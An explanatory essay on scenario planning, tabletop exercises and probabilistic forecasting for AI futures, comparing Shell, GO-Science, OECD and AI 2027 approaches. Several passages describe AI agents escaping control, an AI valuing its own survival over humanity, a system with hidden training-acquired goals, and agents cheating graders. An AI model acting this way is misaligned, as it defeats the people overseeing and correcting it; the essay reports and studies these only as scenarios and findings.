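# Scenario planning and serious games for AI futures, and their limits as forecasts

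## What scenarios, serious games and forecasts are

Scenario planning means writing coherent accounts of how the future could unfold, usually as stories, and using them to think about present decisions. In a serious game, people play through such a scenario to learn, to train, or to let researchers study their decisions. Armies, oil companies and governments have used both methods for decades, and researchers who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have written more and more scenarios since about 2021. The main alternative is the probabilistic forecast, which gives a probability for an event defined clearly enough that the forecast can be scored later.

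Scenarios, serious games and forecasts give different kinds of answer to the same question, such as whether AI systems will automate AI research by the end of 2028. This matters because systems that can do the research could build their own successors, and progress might then be much faster than human staff could manage. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60% or more and called his view reluctant. A scenario planner would write several stories, some with automation and some without, and give no probability. A game designer would assume that automation is under way, ask a dozen people to play presidents and company heads, and watch what they do.

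### The question as a scenario set

A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that planners build to use together. In the planning literature, belonging to a set is nearly part of the definition of a scenario. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* adopts the definition of the futures scholars Spaniol and Rowland, in which scenarios are plausible stories about the future that exist in sets, each a meaningful alternative to the others. "Plausible" here means that a future could happen and deserves attention, which planners judge without assigning a probability. A single detailed scenario that its authors offer as their best guess, and want others to check against events, is better called a scenario forecast.

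*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, addresses almost exactly the 2028 question. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow fast or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete. In "Plateau", companies run short of high-quality data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and by 2027 the interesting work has moved to small, cheap models. In "Take-off", an American and a Chinese company have almost fully automated their own research by the summer of 2028. By design, the set does not indicate which scenario to expect.

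Most planners who build a set of scenarios start from the two-axis method. GO-Science, the British government's science office, explains it for civil servants in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). A team first lists driving forces under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, so that it doesn't miss a whole category. The entries should be specific, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy".

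Next the team places every force on a grid, with importance on one axis and certainty on the other. Forces that are important and fairly certain call for action now, since they will be at work in every scenario. The team carries forward the important but uncertain ones as "critical uncertainties", and GO-Science suggests having at least ten. For AI research, heavy investment in automating it might count as fairly certain, while whether AI systems can come up with new research ideas would count as uncertain. Clark, despite his 60% estimate, thinks AI can already do most of the engineering in AI development but is unsure how much of the research it can do.

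Picking the two axes is the hard part. The team turns each uncertainty into a line between two opposite outcomes, groups the lines, and chooses two that are independent of each other. Otherwise, some of the four combinations will make no sense. It is also easy to combine two uncertainties in one axis. An example axis from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, runs from "rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "slow, uneven adoption". It combines speed with fairness, so it leaves out rapid but unequal adoption, which many people would consider plausible.

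Crossing the axes gives four worlds. With the Centre for Future Generations' two variables, these would be fast progress under one actor, fast progress among rivals, slow progress under one actor, and slow progress among rivals. The think tank's own framework has more factors, so it produced five worlds. Participants add details of work, politics and daily life to each world, then name it. GO-Science warns against giving the pleasant name to the world the team prefers; its own project on a carbon-neutral Britain used names such as "Slow Lane Society" and "Atomised Society".

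The last step is to draw implications by checking how policy options would fare in all four scenarios. Suppose a government is considering whether to hire its own experts to test AI models, and whether to subsidise a national AI company. Hiring the experts would probably be worthwhile in every scenario, which makes it a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. The subsidy might be worthwhile only where progress is slow and the field is open, so it becomes a contingency plan. The government would then want signposts, observable events that show the world moving towards one scenario. An obvious signpost would be a laboratory announcing that its AI had trained a successor without human help.

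Libarynth's *2x2 Uncertainty*, an entry in an online handbook, notes that the method tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. The method also comes from slower-moving fields. GO-Science calls for scenarios set at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty, but the AI question above will be answered in about two.

### The question as a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise is a game in which participants take assigned roles and discuss how to respond to an unfolding crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to Girven, a member of the team, there were 52 sessions in about a year, based on nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

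*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these scenarios. Ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert tells them that a cyberattack through self-driving vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is behind it. The players ask questions, debate objectives and options, and agree on what to recommend to the President. In the second turn, set a week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents under nobody's control, which are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. The players give another round of advice, and in the debrief the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions with hindsight. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the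 crisis. Notetakers record everything, and analysts compare the notes from several sessions to see which judgements the decisions depended on and what capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

Adjudication, a standard component of games, means deciding what effect the players' actions have in the game world. RAND's exercise has almost none, because the designers wrote the second turn in advance and the same bad news arrives whatever the players recommend. This is common in simple tabletops. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency-management agency, describes a basic version in which the scenario stays constant throughout. NATO's handbook defines a wargame as needing decisions by players, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback, and by that definition RAND's exercise is a structured discussion rather than a wargame.

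For games that are adjudicated, *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes a range of methods. At one end is rigid adjudication, where fixed rules settle every result, as in a board game. At the other is free adjudication, where expert referees decide what would happen and tell the players. Rigid rules make sessions easy to compare but cover only what the designer foresaw. Referees can handle a surprising move, but the outcome depends on their beliefs about the world, and in games about AI those beliefs are disputed. *Intelligence Rising*, a game dating from 2018 and based at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, began with free adjudication, and players could choose any action they liked in turns representing two years each.

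Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game closer to the 2028 question. About a dozen people played figures such as the US President, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months. A dice roll set the AI's starting values, and it came out preferring its own survival to the good of humanity. The organisers fixed the speed of AI progress beforehand, following *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Players can learn something from such a game about how a President might react to automated research, but it offers no evidence on whether automated research is coming, because the organisers built that into the game.

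Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, distinguishes wargames from scenario planning by the participants' roles. Planners explore possible futures as a team, while wargamers take opposing sides and have to deal with what the others do.

### The question as a probability

A forecaster's first job is to make the question resolvable, so that people who disagree now will later agree on what happened. "Will AI automate AI research by 2028?" is too vague for that. Clark gives 60% for an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no humans involved by then. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit under 30% for "full AI R&D automation" by the same date, up from about 15%. Some of the gap between the two estimates is real disagreement about AI, but some may come from the wording, and nobody can tell how much without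 a sharper definition.

METR (2025), a research group that measures AI capabilities, tried to make the question more precise with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 AI experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely the rate of AI progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. This question is much better, though the answers can be scored only if AI reaches that level by then.

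Another common approach is to forecast a related event that anyone can verify, even if it is an imperfect match for the original question. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* is a question on a public forecasting site about whether any of three leading machine-learning conferences will publish such a paper before 2028. In June 2026, the combined forecast of 118 people was 63%. The result will be easy to check, but a conference rule against listing AI authors could make the answer "no" even if AI does most of the research.

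Some forecasts give a date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is an example, where the 99% is the share of the work that AI does, not a probability. A forecast date may be the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the first year by which the event is at least 50% likely, and the two can differ. If a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029.

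Once the outcome is known, the forecast is scored, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not happen, the two scores swap. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

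Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes in a 70% chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. More generally, a person who believes *q* and states *p* can expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

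A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 70% forecast will look bad three times in ten. Over many questions, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster called 70% likely should have occurred. Whether AI automates AI research by 2028 is one event, so confidence in anyone's probability for it has to rest largely on their record on other questions.

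### Why a single story has no score

The Brier score needs a probability and a yes-or-no outcome, and a story normally comes with neither. Checking whether the whole story came true shows very little about its author's judgement, because even a well-judged story will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten turns, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty turns, it is about 1%.

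Critics can pick out individual claims that have dates and quantities attached, and count hits and misses. If the author also gave each claim a probability, they can calculate a Brier score as usual. Stories without such claims can't be checked at all. Neither can prescriptive scenarios, which show what their authors think should happen. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). A story in which the world took this advice would not be refuted if the advice were ignored.

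### From Prussian maps to AI stories

Serious games are older than scenario planning. In 1824 the Prussian officer Georg von Reisswitz gave the army a game in which players moved blocks across a map while an umpire settled combat with tables and dice. Half a century later another Prussian officer, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, dropped most of the tables and let the umpire decide. The debate between rigid adjudication (by fixed rules) and free adjudication (by an umpire's judgment) is therefore about 150 years old.

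Scenario planning developed after the Second World War. Crawford mainly credits Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND from 1948 to 1961 and wrote about how a nuclear war might start and what would follow, and Pierre Wack, who brought scenarios into the oil company Shell between 1971 and 1982. Several schools came out of this period, and they never agreed on how to use numbers. Shell's approach selects scenarios for plausibility, a French school starts from the future people would prefer, and a third group of methods adjusts trends using explicit probabilities.

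The AI stories began more recently, in August 2021, when Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year history of the near future. He wrote 2022 as realistically as he could, took that year as given, wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, and he wanted to avoid that. He also hoped that having to write in detail would show him which possibilities were coherent. He found several parts of the story implausible but kept them because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and asked critics to judge it against any equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

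Kokotajlo's essay held up better than he expected. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that companies would turn language models into popular chatbots and that a wave of hype would follow. He also predicted that in 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before answering, and that AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026. He expected US restrictions on chip exports in 2024, two years after they actually began. The chip shortage did not ease when he thought it would, and the flood of AI propaganda that he expected to split the internet into ideological territories never came. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the essay "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but the blog's author was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to write Kokotajlo's sequel, *AI 2027*. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted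 the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviewed the hits and misses with Kokotajlo, who conceded that his claims about chip factories were too vague to score properly and described such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting.

People disagree about how large a role these exercises should have, and four views of their purpose cover most of the disagreement. Planners in the Shell tradition think scenarios should change how decision-makers see the world, and that probabilities hinder this. In the line of work from Kokotajlo's essay to *AI 2027*, a scenario should be a forecast specific enough for critics to check. Game designers believe that people playing roles will make decisions, and provoke reactions, that analysis on paper would miss. Forecasters who score their predictions want calibrated probabilities first, and value stories mainly for helping to estimate them.

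## The view that scenarios should change thinking and carry no probabilities

Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell for part of the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles he published that year, Wack (1985) explained that forecasting had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, so companies came to rely on it. From the early 1970s, the errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous, and they occurred when the world was changing and companies most needed warning. Wack wanted managers to understand the forces at work well enough to recognise a change when it came, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

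He began by separating what was already settled from what was still open. He used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. His example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who has seen it knows that towns downstream will flood within days. The same idea appears in "Plateau", an AI scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, in which record-breaking training runs go ahead in 2026 despite an economic downturn because companies have already paid for the data centres.

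Planners who first identify the predetermined elements can see which uncertainties are real. The blog Futurescreening (2015) draws this point, and a warning about sensitivity analysis, from Chermack and Coons's study of Wack's personal papers. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one variable, such as demand, and holds the others constant. Wack didn't consider this scenario planning, because in the real world one variable never changes alone.

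*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's two articles, describes his twelve years of trial and error in making scenarios useful to managers. Early scenarios that only laid out the uncertainties gave managers nothing to act on. Wack came to judge a scenario by whether it changed how managers saw the world. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* quotes him as writing that scenarios would be "like water on a stone" unless planners changed the decision makers' "picture of reality".

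A later episode at Shell shows why planners of this school are wary of questions about likelihood. In 1984, when oil cost $28 a barrel, Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which it cost $15. Senior managers said they would think about that scenario once the planners told them when the price would fall, how far, and for how long. Nobody could have told them that, and in 1986 the price fell below $15.

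### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

The main evidence for Wack's approach comes from Shell's experience before and after the 1973 oil crisis. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), planners sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Around that time, Shell brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to get the executives to pay attention.

Most of the industry assumed that oil-producing countries would go on pumping as much as customers wanted. Shell's planners asked whether this was in the producers' interest. Some of the countries with the largest reserves had little use for more money, and so little reason to keep raising output. By January 1973 the planners had six scenarios, and at least one of their early scenarios had the oil price tripling. In October war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers cut supplies, and the price at least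 tripled.

In the story business schools tell, Shell's managers had already imagined a shortage, so they reacted faster than their rivals, and one of the weaker oil majors became one of the strongest. Insiders have disputed this. Michael Jefferson, a former Shell chief economist who worked on its scenarios in the 1970s, has challenged the story in print. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell's later scenarios had "far deeper impact" than the famous set, even if they were less brilliant, because senior leaders felt more ownership of them. Shell still had to train people and redesign its whole planning system before the method took hold. strategy+business points to costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that failed, and that Shell might have avoided by heeding its own scenarios. It adds that most companies that write scenarios find it hard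 to base decisions on them.

Shell's planners deserve credit for their reasoning about the oil producers' interests, which was right and which few others in the industry had followed through. Their scenario's match with the actual oil price is weaker evidence of their skill. With six contrasting scenarios, it isn't very surprising that one came close, and without probabilities nobody can tell how much the planners expected it. Shell's success is weaker evidence still, because many things besides scenarios affect an oil company's profits over a decade.

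### The Oxford argument against probabilities

The most active defenders of Wack's approach are at Oxford, around the management scholar Rafael Ramírez. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) divide an organisation's surroundings into an inner layer of suppliers, customers and competitors it deals with, and an outer layer of everything beyond its direct influence, such as the economy, technology and migration. Scenarios describe how the outer layer could transform the inner one.

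Their first objection to probabilities is that nobody knows them in turbulent conditions. A casino can calculate the odds of roulette, and an insurer can count past house fires, but neither method works for the arrival of a new world order, so a number would make a guess look like knowledge. The British government's science office takes the same position in its AI scenarios, distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, which it says no amount of data or calculation will resolve.

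The other objection is that probabilities can lead managers to focus on one scenario. The Oxford planners want companies to stop tying their strategy to a single set of events. If a planner gives one scenario a 60% chance, managers will probably plan for that one and keep the others as an appendix, much as they would with a forecast. A forecaster would answer that the remaining 40% is a lot to ignore. Under the Oxford approach, scenarios need only be plausible, challenging and useful. Plausible here means "neither too improbable nor too familiar", and it is disputed whether anyone can judge that without some idea of probability.

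A third argument, more technical and perhaps the best, is that a probability needs an event that either happens or doesn't, and the stories in a scenario set often aren't events like that. They overlap, the world can move from one into another, and the real future will mix pieces of several. The future can therefore resemble a story in some ways and not others, with no clear answer to whether that story happened.

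Ramírez and colleagues use the engine maker Rolls-Royce as an example. In 2014 and 2015 the company issued five profit warnings and its share price fell by more than half. Early in 2016 about 25 of its executives spent three days writing scenarios for 2040. They reduced twelve scenarios to three: a highly connected world, a world in which India and China rival the United States, and a digital world that benefits some groups and shuts others out. Management then required every investment proposal to explain how it would fare in all three, and rejected those that did not.

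So the scenarios did affect decisions, which is more than many exercises achieve, but it is harder to say whether the decisions were better. One of the article's authors was a Rolls-Royce director until 2017, some of the others helped to run the programme, and there was no comparison group. The article also reports that outlines of the scenarios are already becoming visible, since digital technology favours some groups over others. This is a claim of predictive success, although its authors decline to make predictions, and few people would have doubted that outcome beforehand.

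### Britain's five AI futures

The largest recent application of this approach to AI is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office (GO-Science) published in June with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. Its team built the scenarios from six uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies and countries share the most advanced systems
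- whether AI stays secure and under control
- how far people adopt it
- whether it replaces workers or assists them
- how far countries cooperate

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. The team set the ends of the scale at the limits of what it found plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much better than today's.

Six uncertainties are too many for the usual grid of four worlds, so GO-Science uses morphological analysis, which works out which combinations of many variables make sense together. Its first set of AI scenarios, in 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were incoherent or implausible. Experts then voted for the five of the remaining thirteen that they found most diverse and informative. For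 the 2026 set, the team kept the framework, reviewed the evidence again, and rewrote the stories with help from workshops across thirteen government bodies and from outside advisers such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power and good data. Companies use AI widely but give it little freedom to act, and the economic effect is small. "Open Frontier" has the same slowdown, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Many businesses benefit, and criminals gain tools faster than defenders can respond.

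The next two stories assume the same higher level of capability, at which AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth" people stay in charge of most tasks, allied countries agree on safety standards, and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy" firms replace their staff, only half of the people displaced find new work, and the profits flow mostly to two American companies. Pairing the stories is good design because it shows the reader how much depends on things other than the technology.

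In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task from 2029. The United States and China race each other, and the leading system has picked up hidden goals during training. It already controls critical infrastructure, and officials dismiss the warning signs.

GO-Science wants policy teams to use the five scenarios to work backwards from a future they would like to the steps that lead there, to test a policy in all five, or to ask what a sudden shock would do to their plans. To keep the test fair, the scenarios include no action by the British government. Their makers acknowledge that they generally assumed more capable AI will be more widely used, so no scenario covers the possibility that law, cost or distrust keeps very capable AI out of most workplaces.

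The report says that estimates of likelihood are "outside the scope", but it still implies some. One of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating advanced AI towards 2030, and in the "Open Frontier" scenario they don't. A reader who accepts the finding has to conclude that "Open Frontier" is the less likely scenario.

Users of the scenarios also made their own estimates. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning and treated high AI capability as a baseline instead of an uncertainty. It used "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and left out the two slower scenarios. The officials argued that the question for health care is how Britain uses advanced AI, and they may well be right. But leaving out two of the five scenarios is a judgement about how likely or how important they are. Climate scientists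 have long argued about what happens when users of emissions scenarios assign their own likelihoods.

### What changed between the British sets

GO-Science rushed to prepare the predecessor, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts and warned that parts of the result "may also soon become dated". The office did not publish it until April 2025. The team made all five scenarios troubling on purpose, because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve and because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios left out.

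An appendix to *AI Scenarios 2030* compares the new scenarios with the 2023 set and shows what the team learned. In the slowest 2023 scenario, "AI Disappoints", capabilities had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, and investors were looking for the next big thing. The team replaced it with "Slow Burn" because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. AI at the bottom of the new scale writes nearly all code, so the lower score does not mean that the team expected less of AI.

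Other changes corrected mistakes. Adoption scored only 3 in the old story about mass job losses and scores 5 in the new version, since many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace so many workers. The new "Augmented Growth" story gives the set one mostly pleasant future. The scores are rough, and access to AI in "Slow Burn", for example, is a 2 in the appendix but a 3 in the story.

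The team barely changed the uncertainties after two and a half years of rapid progress. It separated job losses from adoption, moved limits on computing power and data under capability, and renamed a few headings. The questions were still good, but the team needed to rewrite its answers to them.

### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leaves out jobs, politics and war and covers only how capable AI will be. The main uncertainties are whether larger models will keep getting better, whether training in step-by-step reasoning carries over from mathematics and coding to other work, whether AI will learn to remember and keep learning, and whether companies can find enough computing power, energy and data. The paper also covers how much AI will speed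 up its own development.

The scenarios draw on a review of research up to October 2025 and interviews with nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. Each scenario has scores for nine AI abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level.

In "Progress Stalls", the best AI of 2030 is much like the best AI of 2025, and people still have to check its work and supply the context. In "Progress Slows", AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it does many month-long professional projects on a computer with only general direction, though it is still weaker in the physical world. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own. Each scenario has two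 variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI", where memory lags behind everything else.

This set has more numbers than the British one. Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete at least half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. For software tasks, this length had been doubling about every seven months. Each scenario makes a different assumption about what happens to this trend.

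| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
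| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | DNA sequencing costs, 2000–2020 |

If AI could do two-hour tasks in autumn 2025, there is time for about eight doublings by mid-2030, which gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 hours. That is 64 working days of eight hours, or about 21 days of 24 hours, which is close to the figure in the third row of the table. The table's days therefore seem to be 24 hours long, so its "2 days" means 48 hours, more than a working week for a human expert.

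The paper assigns no probabilities, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too great. It lists reasons for and against each scenario's plausibility and concludes that the evidence cannot rule any of them out. This standard is weak, because a scenario with a 2% chance could meet it as easily as one with a 50% chance. The interviews were more informative, because the nine specialists' expectations for AI in 2030 matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Readers therefore learn which scenarios the specialists favoured, but not by how much.

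The argument that stories are not events is also weaker here than for the British set, because the four trajectories are nearly separate ranges on one scale. With agreed cut-offs between 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and beyond, a forecaster could give each range a probability, and METR's measurements in 2030 would show which range was right.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, which released its scenarios in July 2025, has published an unusually full account of its method. The team listed 25 factors that could change big decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. They dropped job losses, for example, because these would result mostly from how autonomous AI becomes. They then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For "Automated AI R&D", the answer is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI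 research at least three times faster. Two of the other questions are whether there is a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team considered two or three questions at a time and discarded combinations of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers eliminates 128 sets, a quarter of the total. The team sorted the remaining sets into about ten stories, then turned these into the published five after comments from 20 experts, none of them directly from industry.

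Some of the rules depend on debatable beliefs. For instance, the team assumed that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race before AI could automate research. They also ruled out scenarios without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but the US leads China by less than a year. An American front-runner could not meet both conditions but a Chinese one could, so the rule implicitly excluded a future in which China leads.

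The team left out a future in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale, but for a different reason. They write that this future is plausible but that misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a reasonable way to choose stories for a workshop, but it means that the mix of good and bad endings is not a sign of what to expect.

The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each path seriously. In one of its charts, the team estimated how each scenario would score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong expert solution. For the end of 2025, the fastest scenario, "Take-off", had a score of 1.21, which was also the median prediction on Metaculus. Someone who read only the stories could easily have taken "Take-off" for a remote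 possibility, even though its RE-Bench score for that year was in the middle of forecasters' predictions.

The three organisations are also not independent of one another. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper, both contributed to the Centre's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised GO-Science. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge advised both GO-Science and the Centre. The Centre's expert group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. The field is small, and all three sets of scenarios contain a slowdown, a steady path and a take-off partly because the same people discussed them.

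### How the sets have aged

By December 2026 AI had overtaken much of what the slower scenarios assumed. The clearest case is "Progress Stalls", in which AI completes four-hour software tasks in mid-2030. By METR's measurements, which GO-Science cites, the best models had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. A long plateau could still begin at any time, but from a much higher level than in the scenario.

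AI progressed even faster in mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues noted that AI had gone from solving 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, to 20% in 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on the test's most difficult tier. In the "Progress Slows" scenario, AI reasons at the level of a mathematics researcher by 2030, but it had reached that level by the end of 2026.

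One premise of the British set was in trouble before the set was six months old. In both of the slower scenarios, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights. But *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that month that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. A defender of "Slow Burn" could reply that a computer can check a proof, that GO-Science expected AI to excel wherever such checking is possible, and that new ideas in strategy or policy are a different matter. The premise would then survive in part, but not for mathematics.

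In "Slow Burn", AI would also write nearly all code by 2030. At one leading company, it was close to doing so four years early. Infobae (October 2026) took the figure in its headline, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, from the company's own securities filing.

In the Centre's "Plateau" story, progress has flattened by late 2026 because good data has run out and investors have lost interest. But Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). AI agents also cheat in the story, as they have in practice. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, found that agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. The Centre expected cheating to hold AI back, but so far it hasn't done so by much.

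Robots have stayed closer to the slow scenarios. In "Slow Burn", they do only precise, repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes such a trial, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

All of the failed scenarios described slow progress, but this is weak evidence that the planners were too conservative. In a period of fast progress like this one, any set would lose its slow scenarios first, because they can fail right away, whereas "Take-Off" cannot fail before 2029, when its decisive events are due. The RE-Bench figure is better evidence that at least one of the sets leaned slow, since it compares the scenarios with what forecasters expected at the time.

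Scenario planners reply that when a set of scenarios goes out of date, its owners should make another. Ramírez and colleagues call scenario planning an iterative process and say that this point cannot be overemphasised. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramírez, Lang and colleagues present methods that take less time and fewer resources. GO-Science replaced its set and tried to make the new one last by describing what AI can do relative to people in 2030 and leaving out predictions about particular models. If the purpose was to change how officials think, a department keeps what it learned from "AI Disappoints" in 2024 even though the story is now out of date.

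This is a fair answer as long as scenarios are updated quickly enough to keep up with events, and so far they haven't been. The Centre worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and published them in July, while warning that one or two months of AI progress can substantially change the likely paths. The first British set was more than a year old when it was published. The OECD's evidence was four months old, which was enough to invalidate one scenario in four.

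An expired scenario can also do harm if it stays in the set. Suppose a ministry wants a plan that is robust across all four OECD futures, and is deciding whether to spend heavily on preparing for AI that does scientific research. The money would be wasted in "Progress Stalls", so that scenario counts against the plan even if AI has already advanced past it. A forecaster would have lowered the scenario's probability month by month as measurements came in. Planners who use no probabilities can only keep the scenario at full weight or remove it, and they will remove it only if somebody notices that it has expired.

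## The view that a scenario should be a forecast that can be checked

As a scenario ages, the AI Futures Project measures how far events have fallen behind it or moved ahead of it, then changes its forecasts to match. The group's best-known scenario includes many dates and quantities to make this comparison possible.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future they hoped would not happen. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote, and they said the scenario was not a recommendation. Their later *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean did much of the research, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make people want to read them.

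They start from the complaint that claims about the future are usually too vague. Someone can say for years that AI might escape human control without deciding who is running it, what its goals are, or why nobody switches it off. A writer who has to describe the next month has to answer these questions. For example, Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team tried to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows down long enough to solve a hard safety problem properly. They couldn't make it realistic, because every version needed governments to cooperate more than the team expected. In the ending they published, people get a few months and are lucky that this is enough. The failed drafts are evidence about the team's beliefs more than about the world, but the team would probably not have noticed the difficulty if they had only written "we should slow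 down".

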